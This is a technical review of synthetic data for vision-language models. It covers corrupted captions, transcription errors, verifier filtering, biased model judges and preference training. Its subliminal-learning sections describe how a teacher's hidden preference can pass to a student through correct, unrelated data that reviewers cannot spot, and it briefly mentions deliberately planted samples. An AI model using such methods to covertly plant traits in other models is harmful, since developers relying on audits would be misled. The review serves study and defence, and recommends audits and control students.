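Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted but Not Broken*, measured the effect of false content. They had GPT-4o replace correct answers with wrong ones in a chosen share of 100,000 instruction records, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model on the result, and tested it on 11 benchmarks. The average score fell from 61.7 with clean data to 49.1 with 50% of the records corrupted and 39.1 with 60%.

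The first 50 percentage points of corruption therefore lowered the score by 12.5 points, and the next ten lowered it by another 10. This is roughly what one would expect if the student tends to adopt wrong answers once they are in the majority. The separate benchmarks fit the same explanation. With half the records corrupted, the score fell from 84.3 to 62.9 on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, but only from 66.9 to 63.8 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test. A yes-or-no question has one possible wrong answer, so all the corrupted records push the student toward it, whereas errors on a multiple-choice question can spread over several options.

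The false records did far more damage than the loss of good ones. A model trained on only 40,000 clean records, the number left at 60% corruption, scored 59.3. Adding 60,000 false records to such a set lowered the score by about 20 points. The damage was also limited to the corrupted type of task. When Gou and colleagues corrupted everything except the visual question-answering data, the model answered visual questions about as well as one trained on clean data.

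The student could still interpret images. Switching off 1.4% of its parameters, chosen because they mattered for corrupted records but not clean ones, brought the score at 60% corruption back to 57.1. Most of the damage evidently came from the student having learned to give wrong answers.

Few real datasets are half false, and GPT-4o wrote these errors on request, so the overall scores don't predict the loss from an ordinary 5% error rate. They are more relevant to a single bad context, such as kitchens with microwaves, where the error rate can easily exceed half.

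### Misread documents produce well-formed questions

Many document pipelines transcribe a page and then have a language model write questions from the transcription. Greco and colleagues describe four streams of generated questions about long documents, one of which works from transcribed text. Together, the four streams produced about 11.4 million question-answer pairs. If 1% of the answers were wrong, the set would contain about 114,000 false records.

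Suppose an invoice shows a total of 1,280 euros, but the transcription has 7,280. On a page of 2,000 characters, one wrong digit is a character error rate of 0.05%, which looks excellent. The generator then produces the question "What is the total amount due?" with the answer "7,280", and the question "Does the total exceed 5,000 euros?" with the answer "yes". Both questions are grammatical, and both answers agree with the transcription and with each other. A reviewer who reads only the text has no reason to reject either pair.

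Newer transcription systems make such errors harder to notice. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, contrasts older text-recognition software, which typically confuses, drops or adds characters, with vision-language models, which may substitute a different word or add text that isn't on the page. A spell-checker that would flag a garbled surname would miss a different but plausible one.

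A model may also correct errors in the text it transcribes. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tests this by altering about 5% of the characters in each document, and notes that the usual benchmarks don't check whether a model copies text as written or silently corrects it. A student trained on corrected transcriptions learns to write what the page should have contained, which weakens its grounding.

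Giving the question writer the page image as well as the transcription helps when the image is clear. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that rewrote captions from both sources restored the name "Hosmer Supply", which the original transcription had garbled. When the model could not use the image to correct a transcription error, it repeated the error. Only about 88% of the project's synthetic images were acceptable, and cropped content and tiny fonts in the synthetic images caused further wrong answers.

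### Preferences that no reader can see

A careful person could find all of these faults by comparing the text with the image. But a student model can also acquire a preference from records that are entirely correct. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student text model can take on a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether subliminal learning also happens in models that take images. They trained two teachers from the same base model. The biased teacher trained on 2,000 pairs of animal pictures with questions such as "Which image would you keep?", and the stored answer was always the target animal, for example a panda. The control teacher trained on the same pairs, but the stored answer was the target animal only half the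 time.

Both teachers then did an unrelated task. They counted the coloured shapes in a picture, which had one to eight of them, and wrote eight two-digit numbers from a range that depended on the count. For four shapes the range was 25 to 49. In one example the biased teacher wrote "34 38 40 42 44 47 49 32" and the control wrote "34 48 25 42 27 33 45 32". Both answers are correct, and neither mentions an animal.

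The team kept a picture only if both teachers had counted correctly and given valid numbers, and selected 8,000 pictures from 20,480 candidates. The two datasets therefore had the same pictures and prompts and differed only in the numbers. For each of four base models, which had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, the team trained two fresh copies, one on each dataset, and tested both on 1,200 panels of six animals.

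The largest effect was for pandas in Qwen2.5-VL-3B when the teachers used greedy decoding. The control student chose the panda 30.5% of the time and the biased student 40.4%, a difference of 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 7.8 to 12.1). When the teachers sampled their numbers instead, the panda effect fell to 1.6 points. The largest effect in the 7-billion-parameter model was 6 points, for dolphins. Preferences for facial features such as beards or hats transferred more weakly. In the 2-billion-parameter model the estimates were between 1.3 and 3.5 points, and most of the confidence intervals included zero.

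These shifts are much smaller than the teachers' preferences. In the runs with sampled numbers, the biased 3-billion-parameter teachers chose their target at least 98% of the time, compared with 12% to 18% for the controls. The students still recognised the animals almost perfectly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the shifts.

In the panda experiment, the effect grew with every increase in data, from 3.2 points with 512 examples to 9.9 points with 8,000. Each run made ten passes over its data, so larger datasets also meant more training steps, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. The effect didn't grow steadily in three other combinations of model and animal.

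The students' wording changed as well. Hatami and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices and removed the animal names from the answers. In the 334 cases where the biased teacher and both students had picked the same picture, the biased student's explanation was closer to the teacher's in 168, the control student's was closer in 71, and the other 95 were ties.

### Why numbers can carry a preference

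Hatami and colleagues explain the transfer with an approximation that holds for small changes. Let θ_0 be the base model's parameters. Training the biased teacher moves them a distance ε along the unit vector Δ, and training the student on the numbers moves them by δ.

```
teacher:  θ_T = θ_0 + εΔ
student:  θ_S = θ_0 + δ

‖θ_S − θ_T‖² − ‖θ_0 − θ_T‖² = ‖δ‖² − 2ε (δ·Δ)
```

If δ·Δ is positive and the step is small enough, the right-hand side is negative, so the student has moved closer to the teacher. The teacher acquired its preference by moving along Δ, so the component of δ along Δ tends to strengthen the same preference in the student.

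It remains to explain why a counting task should make δ·Δ positive. A simple case shows the reason. Suppose the student reduces the squared difference between its output scores and the teacher's on the shape pictures, and let J be the matrix that gives the change in those scores for a small change in the parameters. At the start, the teacher's scores differ from the student's by about εJΔ. One gradient step of size η is then

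```
δ = ηε JᵀJΔ,   so   δ·Δ = ηε ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0
```

Whatever the task, the first step of imitation can't point away from the teacher, and it points towards the teacher if the bias has changed the teacher's scores on that task at all. The calculation holds only if both models start from the same parameters, because otherwise J and Δ would describe different networks.

Training takes thousands of steps on sampled and filtered numbers, so the argument makes transfer plausible but doesn't guarantee it. The student's update also has a component perpendicular to Δ, which can push the preference either way. When Hatami and colleagues trained only the student's first language layer, the panda preference fell by 2.6 points relative to the control.

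### Faithful paraphrases and generated pictures

A teacher can rewrite existing captions instead of generating new content. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested rewriting with text alone in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, several times each. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained words connected to the animal.

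Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, fine-tuned on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases, named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the dolphin effect was still 18.1 points. The researchers read the paraphrases that another model had flagged as unfaithful but did not have people check faithfulness systematically, so they may have missed a subtle difference in tone.

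The effect can also pass from text into pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B only on number sequences from teacher models told to love a certain thing. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated images moved towards that thing. The team then used the students as text encoders for the image generator Qwen-Image. With a student whose teacher was told to love cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original encoder. Preferences for colours, patterns and art styles did not transfer noticeably to the generated pictures.

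Students of a teacher that hated cats also put more cats in their pictures, though the increase was smaller. They picked up mainly the topic and much less of the teacher's attitude towards it. Checking a teacher only for things it favours could therefore miss a topic it dislikes but often brings up.

### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions it can use. In their experiments on text models, transfer first rose with the rank and then fell, peaking at rank 8 for the preference for cats and rank 64 for the one for eagles. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

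The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. One student was trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. With that same prompt, it named wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 0.9% with the default Qwen prompt.

The vision experiments don't resolve this criticism. Hatami and colleagues trained every student with LoRA at rank 8, as did Amjith and colleagues, and neither team reports training all the parameters. The 19-point result from Gisler and colleagues can't resolve it either, because they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and OpenAI does not disclose the service's method.

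The image-generation result partly addresses the concern about the prompt. The cats still appeared even though encoding a request for a picture is very different from continuing a list of numbers. But Nief and colleagues also found that the formatting markers around a chat message can be enough shared context to trigger the effect, and both tasks may include those markers.

The criticism has a gap because Nief and colleagues gave their teachers a preference through a prompt, while Hatami and colleagues changed their teachers' parameters. The first-order argument applies directly only when the teacher's parameters change, and it does not require LoRA. Full fine-tuning may give the student so many ways to match the numbers that it hardly moves along Δ, but nobody appears to have tested this with an image model and a fine-tuned teacher. For now, the vision results provide good evidence of a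 modest effect under LoRA but little evidence about full fine-tuning.

### What to inspect and what to test

Checking a few images from each of many contexts is more useful for finding false captions than checking one large random sample. Twenty captions per context are enough to catch the worst cases. If 60% of a context's captions contain the same error, the chance of finding it in fewer than six of the twenty is about 0.2%. If only 5% contain it, the chance of finding it in six or more is far smaller. Wang and colleagues paid 12 yuan to check a correct caption and 17 yuan to check one with errors, so checking twenty captions in each of fifty contexts would cost between 12,000 and 17,000 yuan at their rates. The contexts can be chosen using objects that usually appear together, such as kitchens and refrigerators, and a tool like the one that found the tablecloths.

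The reviewer has to see the image and, for documents, compare names, dates and amounts with the original page, since a single wrong character does the most harm in those details. Automatic filters can cover more records, but they need an audit first. In tests by Wang and colleagues, even the best models found only a small fraction of the wrong words in real captions.

Reading more samples won't reveal a teacher's hidden preference, because each sample is correct. A developer who is worried about such a preference can use a teacher built on a different base model from the student's. The first-order argument does not apply to that pair, although Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence on transfer between different models as mixed. They also suggest testing the teacher for unwanted traits and recording which model produced each dataset. Recording the source matters for deliberately planted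 samples too, since these can look as harmless as any others.

The most direct check for hidden teacher preferences is to train a second student on the same prompts answered by an unbiased teacher, then compare the two students on questions unrelated to the training task. Both students should use the fine-tuning method, rank and system prompt planned for the final model, because Nief and colleagues found that changing any of these can make the transfer of preferences disappear or reappear.

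## Auditing a verifier before using its accept and reject decisions

A verifier takes false charts and captions out of a synthetic dataset, but it also changes how often every other kind of record appears. Let p(x) be the share of candidates that are of kind x, and a(x) the fraction of those that the verifier accepts. The accepted data then have the distribution

```
p_accepted(x) = p(x) a(x) / Σ p(x′) a(x′)
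```

where the sum runs over all kinds of record and makes the shares add up to one. A verifier that accepted 80% of everything would shrink the dataset and leave the mix alone. A filter changes the mix, for better or worse, only through differences in a(x).

### One pass through the filter

Suppose the chart pipeline produces 1,000,000 candidates, 20% of them with a wrong answer, and the verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The filtering seems worthwhile overall, since it removes 140,000 wrong records and only 40,000 right ones. But suppose 100,000 of the candidates are stacked bar charts, which are harder to read, and 40% of their answers are wrong. The verifier accepts 80% of those wrong answers.

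| | Candidates | Wrong before filtering | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked bar charts | 100,000 | 40% | 57,000 | 32,000 | 36% |
| All other charts | 900,000 | 18% | 703,000 | 28,000 | 3.8% |
| Whole set | 1,000,000 | 20% | 760,000 | 60,000 | 7.3% |

Stacked bar charts make up a tenth of the candidates but more than half of the accepted errors, which the overall error rate of 7.3% among accepted records does not show. Filtering multiplies the odds that a record is wrong by the acceptance rate for wrong records divided by the rate for correct ones. This ratio is 30/95, or 0.32, for the whole set, but 80/95, or 0.84, for stacked bar charts, so filtering barely reduces the odds of error where errors are most common.

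### How accurate the verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when an imperfect verifier is good enough in a simple case, a linear classifier with two classes and unlimited training data. The generator labels a share p of the examples wrongly, and the verifier accepts a fraction φ of the right labels and ψ of the wrong ones. The breakdown point is

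```
p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)
```

The student's accuracy reaches 100% if p is below p* and falls to zero if p is above it, because the student then learns the opposite of the true labels. The condition p < p* means that wrong labels make up less than half of the accepted set. One half is also the threshold at which a student using greedy decoding adopts a repeated caption error. For the chart pipeline, p* is 0.76 overall but only 0.54 for stacked bar charts, which leaves little margin above their error rate of 0.40.

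The team tested the idea on a small transformer trained to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a task where a program can check every answer. The generator's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it kept 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was correct for only 19.2%, so it often failed to pick out a correct answer it had produced.

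New models trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the generator, even though the generator had learned from only 200,000 examples. Filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. Feng and colleagues also tested verifiers that kept every right answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. The new model began to outperform the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which means keeping just over half of the wrong answers. The theory predicts a threshold equal to the generator's error rate, about 0.8 here, so it matches the result only loosely. A likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues are spread over many values, so a single wrong value is rarely more common than the right one.

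A second experiment matters more for choosing a verifier. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on an eighth of a news dataset, wrote summaries for all the articles, and different models then selected which summaries to train on. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Llama-2's selections from its own output worked better, as the measured p* had predicted. A stronger model isn't automatically a better verifier, so a developer has to measure φ and ψ on the data being filtered. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn. That preference raised the score on this test, but it also narrows the data.

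### How repeated filtering narrows the data

A verifier that accepts no errors can still narrow a dataset. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct charts with common layouts but only 50% of correct charts with dense layouts, because overlapping labels look like faults. If each new generator reproduces the accepted set exactly, every round multiplies the odds of a dense layout by 50/95, or about 0.53. After three rounds, the odds are about 15% of their starting value, and dense charts fall from 5% of the data to under 0.8%. Inspecting only the accepted charts could miss this loss, because they would be correct and legible in every round.

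Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed the general case. In their model, a person sees K generated samples and picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the reward the person attaches to sample x. The next generator trains on the picks. When K is large, t rounds give

```
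p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) e^(t·r(x))
```

This is the same distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would reach with reward r and a penalty of strength β = 1/t for moving away from the starting model. Each round of curation therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty. An accept-or-reject filter follows the same formula if r(x) is the logarithm of a(x), so a developer who repeatedly filters and retrains is optimising a reward without having written one down. In the long run, all the probability goes to the highest-reward samples that the first generator could produce. The change is slower with small K, since picking one of four samples can at most quadruple any sample's share in one round.

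The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the team generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes, as expected. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it had chosen, the class shares still drifted further apart every round, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. This second result is the more important one because confidence thresholds are common in data pipelines.

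Mixing in real data limited the drift. When filtered pictures made up a third of each training set, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. In the chart example, if half of every training set is human-origin data with 5% dense charts, the dense share also settles, at about 3.4%, instead of falling toward zero. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the distribution can move from the real data, but it applies only when the curated share is below 1/K, which is 25% for a choice among four.

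Their reward stays fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that change with the model, and lists drifting preferences and lost diversity among the risks. A pipeline comes close to this situation if the developer retrains the verifier on data the verifier accepted.

### Early gains and the verifier's centre

Filtering also affects accuracy over many rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this with linear regression, where y = xᵀθ* + noise and the aim is to estimate the unknown coefficients θ*. A first estimate comes from real data. The verifier has only a rough idea of the answer, namely that θ* lies within a radius r of a point θ_c, its knowledge centre. It accepts a synthetic pair if

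```
|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c
```

where σ_c allows for noise. The distance from θ_c to θ* is the verifier's bias, and a smaller r makes it more selective. In each round the current model generates labels for new inputs, the verifier discards the pairs that fail the test, and the next model trains only on the rest.

In the team's one-dimensional version, suppose the true mean of a quantity is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The verifier accepts any value between −1 and 2, a range centred on 0.5. The table shows the estimates of two developers who started at −0.4 and 0.4, based on only a few real measurements, and assumes unlimited synthetic samples.

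| Round | First developer | Second developer | Gap between them | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real data) | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Many | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first round, the verifier rejects the values that a bad estimate puts far from the centre, which brings the two estimates closer together. This reduction in variance outweighs the bias towards 0.5, so the average error falls. By the third round, most of the variance is gone and the bias has built up, so the developers would have done better to keep their original estimates.

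For one round, Yi and colleagues give the approximate error, in units of the noise variance, as

```
error ≈ m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀
```

where n₀ is the number of real measurements and n₁ the number of accepted synthetic ones. The error without synthetic data is 1/n₀. The factor m₂ is always below 1 and represents the reduction in variance, while m₁ and m₃ come from the verifier's bias and are zero if its range is centred on the truth. More synthetic data shrinks only the first term. More real data shrinks the last term but leaves m₁² untouched, so a better starting model needs a less biased verifier. With the range from −1 to 2, a round of filtering stops paying off once there are roughly a dozen real measurements.

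Over many rounds, the estimate's expected distance from the verifier's centre shrinks towards zero, provided the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The radius affects only how fast this happens. If the verifier sets a limit on only one side, there is no centre, and the estimate keeps drifting away from the limit. Similarly, a rule that rejects captions for being too short, but never for being too long, could push caption length up every round.

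Yi and colleagues then trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The verifier was a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and the team kept the 10% of images it rated highest for each digit. The best result had an FID of 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images degraded badly. However, the strongest verifier had itself trained on all 60,000 real images, so much of the improvement came from real-data information passed on through the verifier. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued earlier or even declined.

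For text, the team fine-tuned SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter language model, to summarise news over 15 rounds. In each round they kept the top eighth of the generated summaries, ranked by overlap with the human-written ones. Scores rose and then levelled off, while retraining without the filter brought no clear gain. The verifier had access to the human-written summaries, so the experiment supports the claim of early gains but doesn't test the effect of a biased verifier.

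### What carries over to multimodal models

The reweighting formula is arithmetic, so it holds for any data and any filter. The link between the breakdown point and a majority of wrong labels is equally general, but if the wrong labels are scattered across different answers, as with the car colours in captions, the right answer may still be the most common.

The convergence results apply to MLLM pipelines only by analogy. Yi and colleagues assume one true set of coefficients and acknowledge that for language there may be no single true model. Nor can anyone specify the knowledge centre of a vision-language model used as a verifier. Yi and colleagues' loop also trains only on the latest model's accepted output, while most MLLM pipelines use a separate teacher, mix in human-origin data and filter once. For a team that filters once, the main risks are errors concentrated in one slice of the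 data and a one-time reduction in rare content. These effects could compound if the student generates the next dataset and the same verifier filters it.

### Vision-language models as judges

Developers often use a vision-language model as the verifier and keep the records it scores above a threshold. Such a judge is useful only if its score depends on the image. Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested this in *MM-JudgeBias* with 26 models and 1,804 examples. Each model scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the team replaced the image with a black or unrelated one, or removed both the image and the question. The table gives the average drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop, so a good judge should be near 1.

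| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | No image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

If GPT-5.1 first scored an answer at 9, and the score fell by the model's average drop when the image was replaced with a black one, the answer would still get about 7.5 and pass a filter with a threshold of 7. The last column is more worrying because the question is removed too, so a high score can reflect little except how fluent the answer is. Newer versions of most of these models exist, so the ranking matters less than the spread. Two capable models can behave very differently as judges, and the larger one isn't necessarily better, since the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters did better than the older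 one with 72 billion.

Judges also miss errors when they are given the image. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) made more than 4,000 flawed versions of about 1,350 good outputs. The flaws included a wrong colour, an extra statue and a percentage changed from 15 to 12, and people checked that each one deserved a lower score. The judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, missed more than half of the flaws in some settings. They did worse on generated images than on written answers, and had particular trouble with spatial relations and fine detail. More reasoning did not reliably help them find the flaws.

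The judges were most reliable when comparing two outputs side by side and least reliable when scoring one output alone, which is how most filters work. A pipeline that generates several answers per image can use comparisons instead, but if both answers are wrong, the comparison will still select a wrong one. Khan and colleagues also found that a judge's explanation sometimes described a mistake that its score did not reflect. Keeping the explanations therefore makes it possible to catch some errors that can't be detected from the scores.

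Some of a judge's preferences are unrelated to correctness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five language-model judges with human readers on 30 pairs of answers, each with one answer in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The readers chose markdown 57% of the time, and four of the judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. With only two readers, the human figure is uncertain by about 13 points, so the 17-point gap is weak evidence, but the 40-point gap is hard to explain by chance. In image captioning, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models tend to prefer their own captions, and that LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other LLaVA models. A judge from the same family as the teacher may therefore accept the habits that the developer wanted to filter out.

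A judge's agreement with people varies widely by task. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured it for Qwen3-VL-30B on six yes-or-no tasks about images, such as whether a picture matches its description or is unsafe. They used macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives the two answers equal weight. Without extra training, the judge scored between 55 and 80 out of 100. Fine-tuning on human labels raised the score for unsafe images from 73 to about 90. But performance on one question format appears to be a poor guide to performance on another. When the team asked a judge fine-tuned on all six tasks to choose the safer of two images, it scored 49, well below the untrained model's 73. A judge trained with RL on the same tasks scored 82.

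### When filtering removed too much

The weaknesses of judge scores showed up in *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset of 24 million samples drawn from more than 200 public sources. The team had Qwen models rate every question-and-answer turn from 1 to 5 on formatting, relevance of the answer, dependence of the question on visual information, and how well the image supported the question. They then trained models with 460 million parameters on subsets above various rating thresholds and tested them on 11 benchmarks. Filtering on a single quality generally brought no improvement over the full dataset, and requiring high ratings on all four also gave worse results than using the full dataset.

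The rating prompts may explain this. The relevance judge was given the question and answer without the image, and the judge that was given the image did not have the answer. Because none of the four ratings compared the answer with the image, the filter had no direct way to detect a false answer. The formatting rating could hardly separate good records from bad either, because 97% of turns scored 4 or 5.

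The filter did remove whole types of task. The two visual ratings were inversely correlated. Chart questions tended to score high on image support and lower on visual dependence, while captioning showed the reverse. Mathematics scored lower on all four ratings. Requiring high scores on all four therefore cut deeply into some types of task without making the remaining answers more accurate. In the formula, a(x) varied with the type of task and hardly at all with whether the answer was correct.

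Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that keeping a broad dataset worked better for them than filtering aggressively, but they limit the claim to their own prompt-based scores and cite other projects in which filtering helped. The experiment also used only one small model. It shows why a developer should compare a filtered dataset with the unfiltered one before assuming that the filter helps.

### An audit procedure

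There is no standard procedure for auditing a verifier. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that the field still lacks a unified framework for auditing synthetic data before training. However, the experiments above suggest what to measure.

The audit starts with people labelling a random sample of accepted records and another of rejected ones, without knowing which is which. The rejected records have to be kept for this, as they are in the framework that Greco and colleagues built. In the chart pipeline, the verifier accepts 820,000 records and rejects 180,000. Suppose reviewers check 400 of each and find 29 wrong answers among the accepted charts and 311 among the rejected ones. Scaling up gives

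```
wrong and accepted:  29/400 × 820,000  ≈  59,000
wrong and rejected: 311/400 × 180,000  ≈ 140,000
right and accepted: 371/400 × 820,000  ≈ 761,000
right and rejected:  89/400 × 180,000  ≈  40,000

ψ ≈ 59 / (59 + 140)  ≈ 30%
φ ≈ 761 / (761 + 40) ≈ 95%
```

An auditor who checked only the accepted sample could estimate the error rate at 7%, with a margin of about 2.5 points either way, but could not estimate φ or ψ. The auditor would also miss the 40,000 good charts that the verifier rejected.

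The auditor then has to repeat the calculation for each slice that matters, such as stacked bars, dense layouts, handwriting or a particular language. A random sample of 400 accepted charts contains only about 43 stacked bar charts, so drawing 100 accepted and 100 rejected records from each slice is better. At an error rate of 36%, 100 records give a standard error of about five percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a bad slice from a good one.

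If a slice has too many errors among its accepted records, the developer can leave it out, generate it with a better model or have people label it. If the verifier rejects too many correct records from a slice, the developer can set a separate threshold for that slice or keep the best records within each slice, as Yi and colleagues did for each digit. Sampling the accepted dense charts 1.9 times as often (95/50) would restore their share, but not the variety that the filter removed.

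The developer next reruns the verifier on records it has accepted, replacing each image first with a black image and then with the image from another record. For questions that require reading a chart, the verifier should now reject almost everything. If 60% still pass, it accepted those records without needing the image. Some of them may contain questions that anyone could answer from general knowledge, which makes them poor visual training data. Two further tests take only slightly more work. The developer changes one number in a correct answer, which should make the verifier reject it, and rewrites an answer with bullet points, which should not affect the decision.

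Finally, the developer compares the verifier with an independent one. A model from another family is a reasonable choice, but a program is better for the chart pipeline. The pipeline's images come from plotting code, so the program can read the values from the code and check which quarter was highest without using the image.

A second verifier helps more when its mistakes differ from the first's. If each accepts 30% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to accept lowers the overall error rate from 7.3% to 2.4%. If they accept the same wrong answers, the error rate does not improve. Even with independent mistakes, the error rate for stacked bar charts falls only from 36% to 32%, because 64% of their wrong answers still pass both checks. Requiring two acceptances also makes the narrowing worse, since dense charts that each verifier accepts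 half the time would pass both only a quarter of the time. It is therefore better to send records on which the verifiers disagree to a person than to reject them automatically.

The labelled samples remain useful for comparing other verifiers and thresholds, but φ and ψ can change when the generator, prompt or question format changes. Repeating a small version of the audit on fresh candidates each time one of these changes costs far less than a training run.

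## Building preference pairs and reward models that depend on the image

A filter evaluates each answer by itself, while preference training uses comparisons. A person or a model looks at two answers to the same question about the same image and marks one as better. The label doesn't record why that answer was chosen, so training can reinforce any difference between the two. A longer answer, a tidier layout or a correct reading of the image can all explain the label, but length and layout are easier to learn.

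### From a comparison to a push

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Let r(v, q, y) be the score for answer y, given image v and question q, and let y_w and y_l be the preferred and the rejected answer. Then

```
P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(v,q,y_w) − r(v,q,y_l) ),   σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))
loss = − log P(y_w beats y_l)
```

The predicted probability P that the preferred answer is better depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. P is 50% at a gap of 0 and 98% at a gap of 4. The gradient that widens the gap has magnitude 1 − P, so it shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.02 over that range. If the preferred answers are nearly always longer, a reward model can reach a gap of 4 from length alone, which leaves almost no gradient to train it to use the image.

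Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the student on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, set out the derivation for models that take images. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF, a high reward with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the student. For the best possible student π, the reward must equal

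```
r(v,q,y) = β log[ π(y|v,q) / π_ref(y|v,q) ] + β log Z(v,q)
```

Z depends on the image and the question but not on the answer, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves

```
m    = β log[ π(y_w|v,q)/π_ref(y_w|v,q) ] − β log[ π(y_l|v,q)/π_ref(y_l|v,q) ]
loss = − log σ(m)
push = β σ(−m) [ ∇log π(y_w|v,q) − ∇log π(y_l|v,q) ]
```

Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, and m is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. The update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its weight, σ(−m), starts at one half and shrinks as the lead grows. A smaller β lets the student move further from the reference before the weight shrinks.

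Suppose a student describes the chart of quarterly sales, in which Q2 has the tallest bar and the axis counts units sold.

| Part of the answer | Preferred | Rejected | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | "Sales peaked in Q2." | "Sales peaked in Q3." | Towards Q2 and away from Q3 |
| Unit | "The axis shows dollars." | "The axis shows dollars." | Almost none |
| Ending | "In summary, the second quarter was the strongest." | (nothing) | Towards adding a summary |

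Both answers contain the same sentence giving the wrong unit. The push raises that sentence's probability in the preferred answer and lowers it in the rejected one, and the two effects nearly cancel, though not exactly, because the sentence follows slightly different text in each. The summary has no counterpart in the rejected answer, so every word of it gets the full push. The correct quarter varies across thousands of charts, so the student can get it right only by reading the bars. But if the preferred answers usually end with a summary, all those pairs push the student towards adding one.

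### Reward models that hardly need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how far reward models rely on such habits. They used three public preference datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers from various models. POVID's rejected answers are standard answers with hallucinations added, and RLHF-V's preferred answers are human corrections of model errors. The team trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from the 8-billion-parameter model InternVL2-8B and replacing its output layer with one that gives a single score. They then repeated the experiment without the images. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs from the same dataset that each reward model ranked correctly.

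| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
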